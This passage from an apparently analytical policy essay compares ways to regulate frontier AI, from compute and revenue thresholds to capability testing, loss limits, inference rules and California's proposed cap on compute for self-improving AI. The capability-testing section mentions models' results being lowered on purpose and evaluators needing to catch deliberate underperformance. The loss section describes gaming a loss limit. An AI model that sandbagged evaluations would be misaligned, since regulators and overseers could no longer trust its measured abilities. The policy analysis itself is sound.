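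Anthropic's position is stronger if the aim is to cover a fixed level of capability. With algorithms becoming three times as efficient every year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the efficiency of late 2023, so the proposed threshold is still less strict than the 10^26 FLOP threshold in President Biden's order was when he signed it. If efficiency only doubled each year, the same run would be equivalent to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the proposal would be slightly stricter than the order. However, even a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss a model like MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and a tenfold cut offsets only about two years of efficiency gains at the threefold rate.

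The dispute is then largely about who has to comply. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue condition of $100 million to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and a later amendment raised it to $500 million. The table shows which of four hypothetical companies would have the heavier duties under California's present rule, under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP alone, and under that threshold with California's revenue condition.

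| Company | Largest model | Yearly revenue | 10^26 and $500 million | 10^25 alone | 10^25 and $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up behind the frontier | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 million | No | Yes | No |
| Leading laboratory with efficient methods | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | $5 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supermarket chain with its own model | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $10 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded laboratory without products | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | None | No | Yes | No |

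A revenue condition answers most of Sacks's objection, because it exempts the start-up and still covers the efficient laboratory. It works less well for the supermarket and the laboratory without products. The supermarket has to comply because California counts all revenue, including that of affiliates, whether or not it comes from AI. The laboratory without products avoids the heavier duties even though it has the largest model in the table. Legislators could replace revenue with spending on AI research and computing, which would exempt the supermarket and cover the laboratory without products.

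A federal threshold could also change the state ones. If Congress adopted 10^25 without overriding SB 53, California's Department of Technology would have to consider recommending the same threshold. Hashim and colleagues report that another federal proposal, a revised FRONTIER Act, would set a federal minimum for AI legislation and recognise self-improving AI as a separate category of catastrophic risk.

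### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker objected to any fixed compute threshold, not only the current ones, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier. Better data, fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning improve a model without adding much to its training compute. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train by the standard approximation, a fifth as much as the older Falcon 180B, but did better on many benchmarks.

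She recommended thresholds that move with the field, such as one covering the top few percent of models released each year, and using them alongside an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. A moving threshold would avoid covering dozens of outdated models in 2028. But it would still rank models by compute, so an efficient model could stay below the threshold while outperforming models above it. Developers would also find it harder to plan, because they couldn't know before a long training run how much compute their competitors were about to use.

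Defenders of compute thresholds answer that a first filter only has to be easy to apply and roughly right, because evaluations follow it. They already accept that it makes mistakes like those in Hooker's examples. A regulator with a small staff can't examine every model, so they consider a rough list of candidates better than none.

This reply works if the filter's mistakes are fairly random and someone can correct them later. Post-training that uses little compute makes the mistakes more systematic, because the filter disproportionately misses models trained with the newest methods. A threshold can therefore be roughly right on average and still miss the models a regulator would most like to see. The EU can correct some of these mistakes by designation, but the American states have no comparable power, so Hooker's critique applies more strongly to them.

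### Regulating the developer

A law could cover companies instead of individual models. Once a company met some condition, such as spending a certain amount on AI research each year, the law would cover all its advanced models, including any it trained or improved cheaply. Self-training would then have no effect on coverage. A post-training run as cheap as DeepSeek-R1's would add little to a large laboratory's yearly spending, but the laboratory's other work would keep it covered.

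Placing duties on companies also fits Kaplan's prediction that leading companies will use more of their compute for experiments and less for any one training run. Several recent proposals take this approach. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants "covered developers" to publish safety frameworks that meet federal standards and to undergo government examination. Independent firms would verify compliance, and in the final phase the government would assign one firm to each area of risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years.

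The main objection is that a small company could do something dangerous by downloading a capable open-weight model and improving it for a few thousand dollars, without coming near the spending condition. A criminal group could do the same with a stolen model. A spending rule can also encourage companies to split research among affiliates or partners, which is why SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue.

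Supporters of a developer-based rule can reply that the companies with the most compute should usually discover dangerous abilities first, as Pilz, Heim and Brown argued. Covering these companies gives governments a chance to study those abilities before others reproduce them. Since the companies' lead may last only a year or two, the rule would need to require them to report what they find early enough to be useful.

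### Testing capabilities

Legislators care about what a model can do, so they could base duties on tests of its abilities. A model would face stricter rules if it could, for example, carry out a long cyberattack without help or guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Such a rule would treat gains from self-training the same as gains from a larger pretraining run. It could also address dangers that don't show up in a general benchmark score, such as a small model that is exceptionally good at hacking but mediocre at everything else.

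The usual objection to relying on tests is that someone has to decide which models to test. Results also come late, and a developer may be able to lower them on purpose. Each new round of post-training can make the last result out of date, so a developer that improves its model every month would need monthly tests or a rule about how much change requires a new test.

Government capacity is another limit. OpenAI's proposed federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, addresses cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-improving AI and loss of control. According to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the framework's main requirement is that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement's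 effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI could keep up with new models.

The institute also offers part of an answer. Because there are roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. A two-stage system could reduce the work further. Covered companies would run short automated tests after every substantial training round, and government evaluators would examine only models that scored above a set level or improved unexpectedly. The tests would cost little compared with training, but evaluators would need to repeat some of them to catch deliberate underperformance.

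### Limiting pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed a limit based on pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A government or a group of laboratories would set a level of loss, and developers would have to meet extra conditions before training a model below it. One advantage over a compute threshold is that a loss limit would account for better pretraining algorithms and cleaner data, which lower the loss even when the amount of compute stays the same.

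A limit on pretraining loss would not catch improvements from post-training because, as Kaplan stressed, these don't affect pretraining loss. If regulators had set a loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's test sample, GPT-4.5, at 0.876, would have crossed it, while the more capable o3, at 0.902, would have been permitted. A loss limit, like a compute threshold, would therefore miss self-training that uses little compute.

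Losses are also hard to compare between companies. The loss per token depends on how a company's tokenizer divides text. If two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 225, the loss per token is 0.90 for a model whose tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and about 1.13 for one whose tokenizer splits it into 200. A regulator could solve this by measuring loss per character, but would still have to choose the text. A model trained mainly on code will predict code better than novels, and a company could improve or worsen its result by changing its mix of training data.

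The test text must also stay secret. A model that saw it in training can partly memorise it, which would make the model look more capable than it is. Under a legal limit, this error would work against the developer. But a developer that wanted its model to stay within the limit could add enough unusual text to the training data to raise the measured loss. Using documents written after training ended would reduce memorisation, but the test would then change each time, making a fixed numerical limit harder to defend.

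A supporter could reply that loss is useful as a second measurement. A regulator that knew both the compute and the loss would notice when a modest training run produced an unusually good pretrained model. If it also tested the finished model, it could better tell whether progress came from pretraining or from later training.

### Rules on inference

Part of the gain from reasoning models appears only when they generate long answers, and no current threshold counts the compute used to generate them. Legislators could regulate this compute separately, for example by requiring cloud companies to identify customers who use very large amounts, or by requiring developers to test each model with the longest reasoning that users can buy.

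Total inference compute is a poor measure of danger, however, because a popular service that answers harmless questions uses far more of it than a single harmful project. In an earlier example, a 100-billion-parameter model made 64 long attempts at one question. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do the arithmetic in about 17 minutes. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than that, and a model this size needs several H100s to fit in memory, but a determined user could still finish in hours. Any practical compute limit that stopped this would also stop ordinary use.

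Inference rules make more sense for large automated operations. Suppose someone runs 10,000 copies of a 100-billion-parameter model, each generating 50 tokens a second. Together, the copies would perform about 10^17 operations a second, which would require 250 H100s running at 40% of peak, and probably many more in practice. A cloud company could notice a customer of that size. It would be harder to notice someone who spread the work over several providers or ran an open-weight model on privately owned chips.

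Requiring developers to test models with long reasoning avoids this weakness, because it doesn't involve surveillance of users. It can't cover every later improvement in prompting or tools, but it would prevent a developer from testing a model with short answers and then selling a version that reasons for much longer.

### Capping compute for self-improvement

The newest proposals target the use of AI to improve AI. California state senator Josh Becker announced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on December 4, 2026, in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. He introduced it on December 7 with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill is at the first stage of the legislative process.

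The bill would cap the share of a company's compute used for recursive self-improvement and make the company wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Companies would also publish monthly reports, checked by independent evaluators, on how much compute they use for safety work and for advancing capabilities. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but he did not name them.

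If a law caps the share of compute a company may use for self-improvement, and the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, the amount it may use also grows fourfold. To hold that amount steady, the state would have to cut the permitted share by about 29% every quarter. Quarterly reviews make this possible, but each cut would probably meet resistance. A company could also raise its allowance by buying more chips for other work, since the cap is a percentage of its total compute.

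The cap would do little to limit self-training that needs little compute. If a company had 10^27 FLOP available in a quarter and could use 10% of it for self-improvement, it could run about 2,000 post-training projects of 5 × 10^22 FLOP each. Barnett found that even severe limits on experiments would have blocked only about half of past pretraining innovations, which also suggests that the cap would have little effect.

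Supporters reasonably answer that the cap mainly targets automated research. Thousands of AI agents that propose methods, write code and run experiments around the clock need a lot of compute, even if each successful idea needs little. The waiting period slows development no matter how little compute each generation of models takes. If a company normally takes four months to use one model to build the next, adding a two-month wait reduces the number of generations from three a year to two.

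What the cap covers would depend largely on the definition. The governor's office limits the term to models that work without human input. That would exclude DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, because people designed the procedure. It might also exclude agents like those in PostTrainBench if a person chose the goal. Focal News describes the term more broadly as AI systems building more capable successors, which might include both. A company could avoid the cap under a narrow definition by having an employee approve each step. A broad definition might cover ordinary reinforcement learning and the coding assistants that nearly all AI researchers use.

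Monthly reports might be the most useful part of the bill. Reliable figures from five laboratories would help settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli over how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, and legislators would also learn how much post-training now costs. Every company would have to separate the categories in the same way, which is difficult when one experiment can serve both safety and capability.

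Other legislators want to go further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, also introduced on December 7, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill in Congress to ban such systems, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. A ban would avoid the need to calculate percentages, but it would make the definition of self-improving AI even more important, because companies would need to know exactly which uses of AI in their own research were illegal.
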